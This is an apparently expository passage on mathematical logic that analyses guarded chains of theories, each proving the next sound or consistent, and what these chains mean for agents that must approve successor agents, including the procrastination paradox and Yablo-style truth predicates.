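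Now suppose that T_0 proved induction up to ε_ω.

1. It would then prove that W_β is consistent for every β below ε_ω. If every W_γ with γ below β is consistent, all the axioms that W_β adds to W_0 are true Π1 sentences. PA proves that W_0 is sound, and therefore that adding true Π1 sentences to W_0 cannot lead to a contradiction. So W_β is consistent too.
2. By Schmerl's theorem, T_0 would prove that PA+k is consistent for every k.
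3. T_0 proves that it has the same theorems as PA+m. Taking m for k, it would prove Con(T_0), which is impossible because T_0 is consistent.

So for each k, T_0 proves that PA+k is consistent, but it does not prove the general statement that PA+k is consistent for every k. The value Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give is therefore correct, provided the notation is fixed in advance.

A finer measure, which Walsh describes and attributes to Beklemishev, also assigns ε_ω to every T_n. It counts how many times consistency statements can be added to W_0 without going beyond the theorems of a given theory. More precisely, it is the supremum of the ordinals β for which the theory contains W_β. PA again has the ordinal ε_0, but PA + Con(PA) has ε_0·2, so adding a single consistency statement can change the value. Each T_n contains W_β for every β below ε_ω, and so it contains their union, W_{ε_ω}. It does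 not contain W_{ε_ω+1}, because the consistency of W_{ε_ω} is equivalent to the consistency of every PA+k. The measure therefore gives T_n and T_{n+1} the same ordinal, even though T_n proves Con(T_{n+1}) and T_{n+1} does not.

A stronger theory never has a smaller ordinal by these measures, so the ordinals never increase along the chain. They also cannot decrease infinitely often, so they are eventually constant. But the theories still differ in how far they can prove induction, if the statements of induction may mention m. T_n proves induction up to ε_{m−n−1}, because it proves that PA+(m−n−1) is sound, and PA proves that each PA+j proves induction up to every ordinal below ε_j. T_{n+1} does not prove induction up to ε_{m−n−1}, since it would then prove its own consistency. The index drops by one from each theory to the next, but "ε_{m−n−1}" does not denote an actual ordinal, because there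 is no such number as m.

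## The false sentence that every theory in the chain proves

Every description of T_n that mentions m depends on T_n proving that ZF is inconsistent. This sentence is not an axiom of T_n, and it is false if ZF is consistent, as we assume. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed in their 2013 paper that T_n proves it. The proof follows the same reasoning that shows the unguarded chain is inconsistent.

### Refuting the consistency of set theory

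Let σ be the sentence

for every n, ψ(n).

This is just Con(ZF). Let T_n + σ be the theory T_n with σ as an extra axiom. PA proves

if σ, then for every n, T_n + σ proves that T_{n+1} + σ is consistent.

To show this, we reason in PA, assume σ, and take any n.

1. ψ(n) holds, so PA proves it by calculation, and T_n proves RFN(T_{n+1}).
2. One instance of RFN(T_{n+1}) is "if T_{n+1} proves ¬σ, then ¬σ".
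3. T_n + σ therefore proves that T_{n+1} does not prove ¬σ. In other words, it proves that T_{n+1} + σ is consistent.

The guarded chain avoided collapse because PA cannot prove that every theory in it proves the consistency of the next. But PA + σ can prove this about the theories T_n + σ, so this second chain collapses. Let B be the sentence "σ holds, and for some n, T_n + σ is consistent". We reason in PA + B and take such an n.

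1. T_n + σ proves σ, and it proves that T_{n+1} + σ is consistent. So it proves B.
2. T_n + σ is consistent and extends PA, so PA + B is consistent.

PA + B thus proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA therefore refutes B, which means that PA proves

if σ, then for every n, T_n + σ is inconsistent.

Since σ is true and PA is sound, every T_n + σ really is inconsistent. So every T_n proves ¬σ.

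Löb's theorem gives a shorter proof, the same as for the unguarded chain but with PA + σ in place of PA. We reason in PA + σ and suppose that PA + σ proves "every T_n + σ is inconsistent". Then every T_n + σ proves that T_{n+1} + σ is both inconsistent and consistent, so every T_n + σ is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, PA + σ proves that every T_n + σ is inconsistent, without the supposition.

PA can prove, without assuming anything about set theory, that every T_n proves ¬σ. If σ is true, this follows from the argument above. If σ is false, then some number codes a contradiction in ZF. PA can check that it does, so every T_n proves ¬σ because it extends PA. The fact that these theories prove ¬σ is no evidence against ZF, because they would prove it whether or not ZF was consistent.

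The false theorem depends on the guard. If the guard uses PA + C instead of ZF, where C is the statement that every PA+k is consistent, then every T_n proves that PA + C is inconsistent. This false theorem is stronger, because a contradiction in PA + C would also be a contradiction in ZF. With the guard that refers to T_0, σ is Con(T_0), so T_0 proves its own inconsistency. T_0 is still consistent if every PA+k is, just as PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent if PA is, although it too proves its own inconsistency.

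### A chain that stops at no particular place

T_n proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, and it also proves that ψ fails for some number. Gödel called such theories ω-inconsistent. T_n is still consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of the sentences ψ(k), which are compatible with ψ failing at a larger number. But its theorems cannot all be true of the ordinary natural numbers.

Every model of T_n therefore contains a nonstandard number that satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF". The model of T_0 constructed in the consistency proof is an example. In such a model, the "proof" ends with 0 = 1, and every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, but it is too long for anyone to write down.

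T_{n+1} proves the false sentence ¬σ, so it is unsound, even though T_n proves that it is sound. In particular, T_n proves "if T_{n+1} proves ¬σ, then ¬σ". This instance of RFN(T_{n+1}) is false, because T_{n+1} does prove ¬σ. The proof in T_n is valid, but it uses a false axiom, the corresponding sentence in the soundness clause, "if ψ(n), then if T_{n+1} proves ¬σ, then ¬σ".

For each particular k ≥ 1, T_0 proves RFN(T_k). For each particular k, it also proves that T_k proves any given instance of RFN(T_{k+1}), since the proof can be checked in PA. But T_0 also proves that the chain breaks at m, because T_m has only the theorems of PA and so does not prove Con(T_{m+1}).

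An agent that uses T_0 can thus approve a successor that uses T_1, and it can prove that the agent of generation 1,000,000 will be able to approve a successor in the same way. It can also prove that some later generation will be left with only PA, but it cannot name that generation, because for each specific number n, T_0 proves that this happens after generation n.

### Which theorems can be false

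Unsound theories can still be reliable about many questions. Since every T_n is consistent, all its Π1 theorems are true, including those of the form "this program never halts". For example, T_n correctly proves that a program that searches for a contradiction in PA+1,000 will run forever.

Σ1 theorems do not have this guarantee. Suppose a program tests the numbers 0, 1, 2, ... in turn and halts when it finds the code of a contradiction in ZF. T_n proves that this search will end, but it never will. No observation can refute the theorem. If the program runs for a billion steps without halting, T_n can prove that the search needs more than a billion steps, which is consistent with that theorem.

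If T_n proves that a search will end within a specific number of steps, such as a billion, then the search will end by then. PA can prove or refute any such claim by calculation, so a consistent extension of PA proves it only if it is true. T_n therefore doesn't prove any such bound for the search through ZF. Σ1 theorems without a bound are also true if PA, or any PA+k, already proves them, because all of those theories are sound. A Σ1 theorem of T_n can be false only if T_n needs its false axioms to prove it.

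Goodstein's theorem has the form "for every x, some y passes this mechanical test", which logicians call Π2. Every T_n proves it, but the consistency of T_n isn't enough to show that it is true. We can trust it because PA+1 also proves it.

All the false theorems can be traced to the inconsistency of ZF in the following sense. Suppose that T_n proves φ. Then T_0 also proves φ, and ZF can check the proof. By the argument in the consistency proof, ZF also proves that if ZF is inconsistent, then T_0 has the same theorems as PA+m, and all of these are true. So ZF proves

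if ZF is inconsistent, then φ.

It follows that ZF never refutes a theorem of T_n. If it did, it would also prove its own consistency, which is impossible. Ordinary mathematics, as formalized in ZF, would therefore never contradict what an agent proved in T_0. Refuting ¬σ requires an assumption that ZF does not prove, such as the consistency of ZF.

Łełyk and Walsh call a theory n-consistent if it is consistent with all true Π_n sentences, which have n alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "for every". They point out that Visser's theories are not even 1-consistent. The theories are inconsistent with the true Π1 sentence σ, so they fail at the first level above plain consistency. In extensions of a weak arithmetic, 1-consistency is equivalent to having no false Σ1 theorems.

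### A button that no agent presses

The chain's developers did not want an agent to use these theories as its beliefs, because the theories are unsound, so Fallenstein constructed a replacement. The harm to an agent may extend beyond questions about set theory. The problem in Yudkowsky's note "The Procrastination Paradox", listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), shows how an agent can be wrong about its own successors.

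Suppose that there is one agent for each time 0, 1, 2, ..., and that each of them can press a button. It doesn't matter when an agent presses the button, as long as one of them eventually does. Each agent would rather leave the job to a later one. We can derive the failure for the guarded chain by giving agent n the following program:

Agent n searches for a proof in T_n that some agent after n will press the button. If it finds one within the time limit, it does nothing. Otherwise, it presses the button.

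The time limit is a simple function of n, long enough to calculate ψ(n) and carry out a short argument. T_n can now prove that some agent after n will press the button.

1. By its program, agent n+1 presses the button unless it finds a proof in T_{n+1} that some agent after n+1 will press it.
2. If it finds such a proof, then by RFN(T_{n+1}) some agent after n+1 will press the button.
3. In both cases, some agent after n presses the button.

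Agent n finds this proof and does nothing. Every other agent does the same, so no agent ever presses the button. Every T_n therefore proves another false Σ1 sentence, "some agent after n presses the button". In a model of T_n, an agent presses it, but at a nonstandard time.

Each agent has trusted a successor's proof without seeing it, which is the kind of inference the chain was designed to allow. The inference would be harmless if the soundness claims were true, because agent n+1 would then wait only if some later agent was going to press the button.

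A deadline prevents this too. Suppose that an agent must press the button by time 1,000, and that each agent up to then waits only if it can prove that a later one will press the button in time. No agent after agent 1,000 can meet the deadline, and a consistent theory cannot prove that one will. So agent 1,000 presses the button unless an earlier agent already has. PA can check the sentence "Some agent presses the button by time 1,000", and the theories are reliable about such sentences. They fail when the goal is that something happens eventually, with no time limit.

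### No chain of this kind is sound

A cleverer construction would not avoid the false theorems. Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that if every theory in an infinite sequence extends PA and proves the reflection principle for the next, then the theories have only nonstandard models, so none of them is sound. The theorem assumes that an arithmetical formula defines the sequence. In an online discussion, a commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's write-up of the procrastination paradox used this assumption without stating it, and Fallenstein agreed. The commenter added that not every sequence satisfies the assumption, but any sequence an AI could use must.

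Pakhomov and Walsh have published a sharper result for sequences that a program can list. It concerns only Π3 sentences, which have the form "for every x there is a y such that every z passes this mechanical test". A theory is Π3-sound if all its Π3 theorems are true or, equivalently, if it is consistent with every true Π2 sentence. They prove that no program lists a sequence in which the first theory is Π3-sound and every theory proves that the next is Π3-sound.

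The proof again deletes the first theory. Let F be the sentence "some program lists a sequence S_0, S_1, S_2, ... of extensions of PA, where S_0 is Π3-sound and every S_n proves that S_{n+1} is Π3-sound". (Pakhomov and Walsh use a weaker arithmetic than PA.) We reason in PA + F and take such a sequence.

1. Let G be the sentence "for every n from 1 onwards, S_n extends PA and proves that S_{n+1} is Π3-sound". G is true and has the Π2 form, because it says that certain proofs exist for every n. So S_0 + G is consistent.
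2. S_0 proves that S_1 is Π3-sound. With G, this means that the sequence S_1, S_2, S_3, ... has all the properties that F requires. So S_0 + G proves F.
3. S_0 + G is consistent and extends PA, so PA + F is consistent.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA + F is therefore inconsistent, so F is false.

The corresponding argument against the unguarded chain required PA to prove that every theory in the chain proves the consistency of the next. Here, S_0 does not have to prove G, because a Π3-sound theory is consistent with G as long as G is true. The argument fails for the guarded chain only because T_0 is unsound. T_0 refutes the true sentence that every theory in the chain proves the soundness of the next.

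Antonio Montalbán and Volodya Shavrukov each asked whether a sequence that no program can list might do better. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how complicated its definition is, and on what it means to prove something about "the next theory". Suppose that a formula assigns to each n a program that lists the axioms of T_n. On their uniform reading, T_n must prove that the formula assigns some program to n+1, and that any theory it assigns is m-consistent. For every m from 2 onwards, no Σ_m formula defines a sequence of m-consistent theories with this property, but some Π_m formula does. (Σ_m formulas are like Π_m formulas but start with "for some".)

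The theorem covers every arithmetical definition if the theories prove full reflection principles on the uniform reading. A sound theory is m-consistent for every m, and any arithmetical formula is equivalent to a Σ_m formula for large enough m. A sound chain with an arithmetical definition would therefore contradict the theorem for some m.

The assumption about definitions is unnecessary if the theories can also talk about sets of numbers. Walsh reports that there is no infinite sequence of extensions of ACA_0 in which every theory proves only true sentences of the form "for every set X, ..." and also proves that the next theory has this property. (As before, the rest of the sentence quantifies only over numbers.) In the proof by Pakhomov and Walsh, a set of numbers codes the sequence, and no formula has to define that set. A true sentence of the form "for some set X, ..." implies that the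 sequence without its first theory exists. The first theory must be consistent with this sentence, and the rest of the proof is as before.

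## Chains that claim less and prove nothing false

The false theorems appear because each T_n proves so much about T_{n+1}. If each theory proves only that the next is consistent, all the theories in the chain can be sound. Fallenstein and Paul Christiano built such a chain at the December 2013 workshop. We call its theories K_0, K_1, K_2, ... to distinguish them from the T_n:

K_n = PA + "if ψ(n), then K_{n+1} is consistent"

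The guard ψ(n) is again the condition that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF. But K_n has only one extra axiom, while T_n has one for every formula. If ZF is consistent, PA proves ψ(n) by calculation, and K_n proves Con(K_{n+1}).

The consistency proof for T_0 also works for K_0. If the guard failed, the theories below the failure would be P_0, P_1, P_2, ..., where P_0 is PA and P_{k+1} is P_k + Con(P_k). ZF proves that all of these are consistent.

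Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay had already answered Gaifman's question with a computable chain of sound theories of this kind. The limit they found applies here too, so PA cannot prove that every K_n proves the consistency of the next theory.

### How consistency gives soundness

Since K_{n+1} is consistent, the extra axiom of K_n is true. All its other axioms are axioms of PA, so K_n is sound.

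The same reasoning fails for T_n. Its extra axioms are true only if T_{n+1} is sound, which depends on whether T_{n+2} is sound, and so on without end. The extra axiom of K_n is true as long as K_{n+1} is consistent, which we can prove without assuming that any theory in the chain is sound.

The argument that every T_n refutes σ, the sentence that all the guards hold, also fails for the theories K_n. It relied on T_n proving "if T_{n+1} proves ¬σ, then ¬σ", so that T_n + σ proves that T_{n+1} + σ is consistent. But K_n + σ proves only that K_{n+1} is consistent, and K_{n+1} might be consistent and still refute σ. The theories K_n + σ therefore do not form a second chain that collapses.

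K_n fails to prove some instances of reflection for Σ1 sentences even for PA. Let π be the extra axiom of K_n. It is a Π1 sentence, because a machine can check ψ(n). Suppose that K_n proved "if PA proves ¬π, then ¬π". Since K_n also proves π, it would prove that PA does not prove ¬π, and therefore that PA + π, which is K_n itself, is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, K_n cannot prove this if it is consistent.

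### A whole chain below PA+1

Every T_n contains all the theories PA+k. The K_n are much weaker. The same induction as before shows that each K_n contains every P_k, but PA+1 contains every K_n.

First, PA+1 proves that every P_k is consistent. We reason in PA+1, by induction on k.

1. PA is consistent, by the reflection principle for PA.
2. Suppose that P_k is consistent. P_{k+1} has the same theorems as PA + Con(P_k), so if it were inconsistent, PA would prove ¬Con(P_k).
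3. By the reflection principle for PA, ¬Con(P_k) would then be true, which contradicts the supposition.

Second, PA proves that if every P_k is consistent, then every K_n is consistent. If ZF is inconsistent, K_n has the same theorems as P_j, where j is the distance from n to the next failure of the guard. If ZF is consistent, K_n is consistent by the usual proof, which can be formalized in PA. So PA+1 proves Con(K_{n+1}) for every n, and therefore proves the extra axiom of every K_n.

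So the K_n are sound even if ZF is inconsistent, because PA+1 is sound. The consistency of ZF only affects whether the chain goes on forever. PA+1 could also replace ZF in the guard of this chain, because it proves that every P_k is consistent. However, no guard based on a single PA+k works for the soundness chain.

No K_n proves Goodstein's theorem, although every T_n does. Suppose that K_n, which is PA + π, proved it. Then PA would prove

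for every x, the Goodstein sequence starting from x reaches 0, or π has a counterexample.

If K_n proved the theorem, PA would prove that a certain program always halts. The program takes a number x, computes the Goodstein sequence starting from x while searching for a counterexample to π, and halts when the sequence reaches 0 or it finds a counterexample. Since π is true, the program can halt only when the sequence reaches 0. But the length of the sequence grows so quickly with x that it eventually exceeds the running time of any program that PA proves always halts. So K_n cannot prove the theorem.

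### Goals that say something never happens

An agent that uses K_n can still justify a successor for many goals, because K_n proves the reflection principle for Π1 formulas for K_{n+1}. Fallenstein derives this from consistency, reasoning in K_n about an arbitrary Π1 formula φ(x).

1. Suppose that K_{n+1} proves φ(x) for some x, but φ(x) is false.
2. Then some number is a counterexample to φ(x). PA can check it, so PA proves ¬φ(x).
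3. K_{n+1} extends PA, so it proves both φ(x) and ¬φ(x). This contradicts Con(K_{n+1}).

To build a successor, the parent must prove that, for every action b, the conditional "if the successor takes b, then G" is true if K_{n+1} proves it. If G is a Π1 sentence and a machine can check whether the successor takes b, then the conditional is also Π1, and the parent can complete the proof.

Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world". It is a Π1 sentence if, for each time t, a machine can check whether the world still exists at t. A machine can do this if the world is computable and only a bounded amount of computation can happen before t. Any other goal of the form "X never happens" is Π1 if a machine can check in the same way whether X has happened by t. A goal with a deadline is also Π1, because a machine can check outright whether it is met.

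"Some agent eventually presses the button" is a Σ1 sentence, and K_n does not have the reflection principle for such sentences. An agent in this chain may therefore be unable to justify a successor, even if that successor would press the button.

### The ordinal of the consistency chain

K_n proves Con(K_{n+1}), which K_{n+1} does not prove, so these theories get weaker too. The note proves that their proof-theoretic ordinals are eventually constant. Fallenstein conjectured that they all have the ordinal ε_0, like PA, but had not had time to check.

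By the usual measure, the conjecture is correct. *Characterizations of Ordinal Analysis* (Walsh 2022) states a theorem that logicians commonly attribute to Kreisel. If a theory extends ACA_0, has a mechanically checkable list of axioms, and proves no false sentence of the form "for every set X, ...", then adding a true sentence of the form "for some set X, ..." leaves its ordinal unchanged. (As before, the rest of each sentence quantifies only over numbers, so both forms include every arithmetical sentence.) The extra axiom of K_n is true, so adding it to ACA_0, which has the same arithmetical theorems as PA, leaves the ordinal at ε_0.

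For Π1 axioms, we can prove this with the same trick that gave T_n the largest possible ordinal. Suppose that ACA_0 + π proves that an ordering R is well-founded, where π is a true Π1 sentence. Let R* be R without the numbers z for which some k ≤ z is a counterexample to π.

1. If π is true, R* is the same ordering as R, and R is well-founded.
2. If π is false, R* contains only finitely many numbers.
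3. ACA_0 can prove both of these facts, so it proves that R* is well-founded without assuming π.

The earlier precaution about linearity applies here too. Since π is true, R* has the same length as R. So π does not let ACA_0 prove that any longer ordering is well-founded.

The finer measure, which counts added consistency statements, assigns ε_0·2 to PA + Con(PA), while the usual measure leaves the value at ε_0. Joosten (2012), in *Π^0_1-ordinal analysis beyond first-order arithmetic*, notes that a third measure, based on Π2 theorems, also leaves it at ε_0. *A Note on Iterated Consistency and Infinite Proofs* (2017) calls the finer ordinal particularly significant for theories with strong Π1 axioms, because the other measures do not capture them.

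Each further consistency statement adds another ε_0, so P_k has the ordinal ε_0·(k+1). K_n contains every P_k, so its ordinal is at least ε_0·ω. To establish that it is no larger, we need to show that K_n does not prove the single sentence "every P_k is consistent". Suppose K_n did prove it. We then reason in K_n + ¬Con(ZF).

1. ZF is inconsistent, so K_n has the same theorems as some P_j. Therefore K_n is consistent.
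2. ¬Con(ZF) is a Σ1 sentence that holds here, so K_n proves it. Therefore K_n + ¬Con(ZF) is consistent.

K_n + ¬Con(ZF) would thus prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent, which means K_n would prove Con(ZF). But ZF contains PA+1, which contains K_n, so ZF would prove its own consistency. Every K_n therefore has the ordinal ε_0·ω by the finer measure. Fallenstein's conjecture fails for this measure, but the ordinals are still constant along the chain.

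### Counting down with Π2 sentences

"Every request eventually gets an answer" is a Π2 sentence: for every request there is a time at which a machine can find the answer. An agent with such a goal needs the reflection principle for Π2 sentences to justify a successor. This principle is equivalent to the reflection principle for Σ1 sentences.

Pakhomov and Walsh construct a computable sequence of theories in which each proves that every Π2 theorem of the next is true. They start from EA, a weak arithmetic with induction only for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded. Let Q_0 be EA, and let Q_{j+1} be EA + "every Π2 theorem of Q_j is true". Let IΣ2 be the fragment of PA with induction only for Σ2 formulas. The nth theory in their sequence is EA + φ_n, where φ_n is the sentence

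for some p and some false Σ1 sentence s, p codes a proof of s in IΣ2, and every Π2 theorem of Q_{p−n} is true.

(If n is larger than p, p−n counts as 0.) IΣ2 is sound, so no ordinary number can be such a p. Here p plays the role that m played in the descriptions of the T_n.

EA + φ_n proves that every Π2 theorem of EA + φ_{n+1} is true. We reason in EA + φ_n and take p and s as described.

1. EA can check each number up to n and show that it does not code a proof of a false Σ1 sentence in IΣ2. If one of them codes a proof of a Σ1 sentence, that sentence is true, and EA proves it. So p is greater than n.
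2. Therefore p−n is one more than p−(n+1), and Q_{p−n} is EA + "every Π2 theorem of Q_{p−(n+1)} is true". By φ_n, this theory has no false Π2 theorems.
3. Add two true sentences to it: "p codes a proof of s in IΣ2", which a machine can check, and "s is false", which is Π1. True sentences of these kinds cannot produce a false Π2 theorem. If they did, they would also produce a false Σ1 theorem A, and the theory would already prove "A, or one of the added sentences is false". This is a false Σ1 sentence, so it cannot be a theorem.
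4. The enlarged theory proves φ_{n+1}. So EA + φ_{n+1} has no false Π2 theorems.

We still have to show that EA + φ_n has no false Π2 theorems. Let H be the sentence "IΣ2 has a false Σ1 theorem". IΣ2 proves by induction on x that every Π2 theorem of Q_x is true, so IΣ2 + H proves φ_n. It is therefore enough to show that IΣ2 + H has no false Π2 theorems. Suppose it had such a theorem, B.

1. Since B is a false Π2 sentence, ¬B follows from some true Π1 sentence ρ. So IΣ2 + ρ proves ¬H, which means that all Σ1 theorems of IΣ2 are true.
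2. In particular, IΣ2 + ρ proves "if IΣ2 proves ¬ρ, then ¬ρ". It also proves ρ, so it proves that IΣ2 + ρ is consistent.
3. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, IΣ2 + ρ is inconsistent, so IΣ2 proves ¬ρ. But ¬ρ is false, and IΣ2 is sound.

These theories are still unsound, because each of them proves the false sentence H. But H is Σ2, so it lies outside the class of sentences for which each theory proves the next one sound. The T_n, by contrast, prove a false Σ1 sentence.

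### A sound chain for Π2 sentences

We can avoid H as well by using a guard. Arithmetic cannot define truth for all its sentences at once, but for any fixed m there is a formula for the truth of Σ_m sentences, and another for Π_m sentences. Let χ(n) be the condition

if n codes a proof of a Σ1 sentence in ZF, then that sentence is true

and let

L_n = PA + "if χ(n), then every Π2 theorem of L_{n+1} is true".

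This guard is a variant of one that Łełyk and Walsh use. Keeping the old guard ψ(n) would not work, because the argument that T_n refutes σ needs reflection only for the Σ1 sentence ¬σ.

If ZF has no false Σ1 theorems, all the L_n are sound. The proof starts in ZF. Suppose that ZF has a false Σ1 theorem, and let m be the smallest code of a proof of one. Then χ(m) is false, so the extra axiom of L_m is true, and L_m is sound. The extra axiom of L_{m−1} is therefore true as well, and so on up to L_0. So ZF proves

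if L_0 has a false Σ1 theorem, then ZF has none.

Now step outside ZF, and suppose that L_0 proves a false Σ1 sentence A.

1. ZF + ¬A proves that L_0 has a false Σ1 theorem, namely A. So it proves that ZF has none.
2. In particular, ZF + ¬A proves that ZF does not prove A, and therefore that ZF + ¬A is consistent.
3. So ZF + ¬A is inconsistent, and ZF proves A. This contradicts the assumption that ZF has no false Σ1 theorems.

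So L_0 has no false Σ1 theorems, and therefore no false Π2 theorems. Every χ(n) is true and provable in PA, because if n codes a ZF proof of a Σ1 sentence, that sentence is true, and PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. L_n can therefore remove its guard and prove that every Π2 theorem of L_{n+1} is true. This claim is equivalent to a Π2 sentence, so if L_n has no false Π2 theorems, the claim is true and L_{n+1} has none either. Since L_0 has none, no theory in the chain does. All the extra axioms are therefore true, and all the L_n are sound.

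Every L_n proves Goodstein's theorem, because L_{n+1} extends PA, and PA proves that, for each Goodstein sequence, PA can prove that the sequence terminates. By Kreisel's theorem, the usual proof-theoretic ordinal of each L_n is still ε_0.

The agents with the button do better if agent n searches for its proof in L_n instead of T_n. L_0 is sound, so agent 0 waits only if a later agent will press the button, which means that some agent presses it.

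L_n has the same reflection principle that led the agents using T_n to wait forever, but the time limit changes the outcome. An agent that can prove χ(n) in time follows the earlier argument and waits. But sometimes n codes a proof in ZF of a true Σ1 sentence whose shortest proof in L_n is enormously long. The agent with that number runs out of time and presses the button. No computable time limit is long enough for every agent, because if one were, no agent would ever press the button, and L_0 would have a false theorem.

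### The boundary at 2-consistency

Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list a descending sequence for the next level, Π3-soundness (equivalently, 2-consistency). Their argument does not rule out the L_n, because a theory with no false Π2 theorems may still be inconsistent with the true Π2 sentence stating that the whole sequence descends.

If we raise every level in the definition of L_n by one, the guard becomes "if n codes a proof of a Σ2 sentence in ZF, then that sentence is true", and the rest of the axiom becomes "every Π3 theorem of the next theory is true". The resulting theories are still sound if ZF has no false Σ2 theorems. But not all of them can remove their guards, because although PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, ZF proves some true Σ2 sentences that PA does not.

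Łełyk and Walsh get around this by returning to Visser's form of the guard, in which the condition is part of the definition of the axiom set. For the original guard, the two forms gave the same theories, because PA could check the condition. At higher levels they come apart. In a simplified form, with ZF in place of the weaker theory that they use, their chain for m-consistency is

The theory Z_n is PA + "Z_{n+1} is m-consistent" if every Σ_m sentence with a ZF proof coded by a number up to n is true, and PA otherwise.

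If all Σ_m theorems of ZF are true, the condition always holds, so each Z_n has the unconditional axiom without having to prove the condition. The axiom is true, so these theories are sound as well.

The price is a more complicated description of the sequence. Łełyk and Walsh consider several ways to encode a sequence of theories. In the one that corresponds to the chains so far, which they call the slice encoding, a formula τ(n, x) expresses that x codes an axiom of the nth theory. For theories that extend PA, their results for this encoding are:

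- For every m, some Σ_m formula defines a sequence of m-consistent theories in which each proves the m-consistency of the next.
- For m ≥ 2, some Π_{m−1} formula does so too.
- For m ≥ 2, no Σ_{m−1} formula does.

For 2-consistency, a Π1 formula is therefore enough, but a Σ1 formula, which would let a program list the axioms, is not.

The second result uses a version of a trick due to William Craig. When m = 2, the condition for Z_n is that finitely many Σ2 sentences are true, which means that there is a list of witnesses for them. Checking a given list is Π1, but requiring that a list exists makes the condition Σ2. Łełyk and Walsh therefore repeat the extra axiom s times, joined by "and", where the number s codes the list. To determine whether such a sentence is an axiom, we count the repetitions, decode the list and check the witnesses. This condition is only Π1, because the list can be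 decoded from the sentence.

Since the condition always holds, Z_n is PA plus one sentence, and a program can write down that sentence for every n. This does not contradict Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem, because Z_n proves the m-consistency of "the theory that τ describes for n+1". To prove the m-consistency of the theory as the program lists it, Z_n would have to prove that the two descriptions agree, which requires proving the condition for n+1. For m ≥ 2, the theorem implies that some Z_n cannot prove that condition. An agent that learns its successor's axioms by reading the successor's program would have the same problem.

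### Truth predicates and Yablo's paradox

The guarded chain of truth predicates in *Waterfall Truth Predicates* does not weaken the claim. If the guard holds at n, a sentence whose truth predicates all have an index above n is true_n if and only if it holds. According to the post, these predicates should yield the guarded soundness chain, which would make the theory unsound. The post also proves directly that the theory is unsound, using a version of Stephen Yablo's paradox.

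The diagonal lemma gives an infinite sequence of sentences Y_0, Y_1, Y_2, ..., where Y_n is equivalent to

for every k > n, Y_k is not true_k.

No sentence in the sequence refers to itself. Every truth predicate in Y_n has an index above n, so the axiom for True_n should apply to Y_n. Now suppose Y_n.

1. Then Y_{n+1} is not true_{n+1}.
2. Also, for every k > n+1, Y_k is not true_k. This is equivalent to Y_{n+1}, so Y_{n+1} holds.
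3. PA proves the guard for n+1, so by the axiom for True_{n+1}, Y_{n+1} is true_{n+1}. This contradicts step 1.

The theory therefore proves ¬Y_n for every n, and by the axiom for True_n it also proves that Y_n is not true_n. Y_0 is the statement that, for every n > 0, Y_n is not true_n. The theory thus proves every instance of Y_0 but refutes Y_0 itself, so no interpretation of the truth predicates over the ordinary natural numbers can satisfy all the axioms.

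The post notes that the theory would be inconsistent if it could carry out this reasoning itself. But to do so it would have to treat all n at once, which requires all the guards. If the axioms allow the index to be a variable, the theory can derive a contradiction from the assumption that all the guards hold. It then proves that some guard fails, and therefore that ZFC is inconsistent, just as the T_n prove that ZF is.

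With the comment's correction, in which the guard covers all the numbers up to n, the consistency proof also shows which of Yablo's sentences hold in a model where ZFC is inconsistent. If m is the smallest code of a contradiction in such a model, then True_m and all later predicates apply to nothing. So Y_{m−1} holds and is true_{m−1}, and all the earlier sentences in the sequence are false. The exception the theory needs to refute Y_0 is therefore Y_{m−1}, whose index is nonstandard.

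Yablo's sentences quantify over the index, a case the comment left open. But every index in Y_n is explicitly larger than n, and restricting the axioms to exclude such sentences would seem arbitrary.

The post's author suspected that the consistency chain has no counterpart for truth predicates. One reason to agree is that PA can define truth for Σ_m sentences for any fixed m, so predicates limited to those sentences need no descending chain. Predicates without that limit apply to every sentence about the later predicates, including Yablo's sentences.
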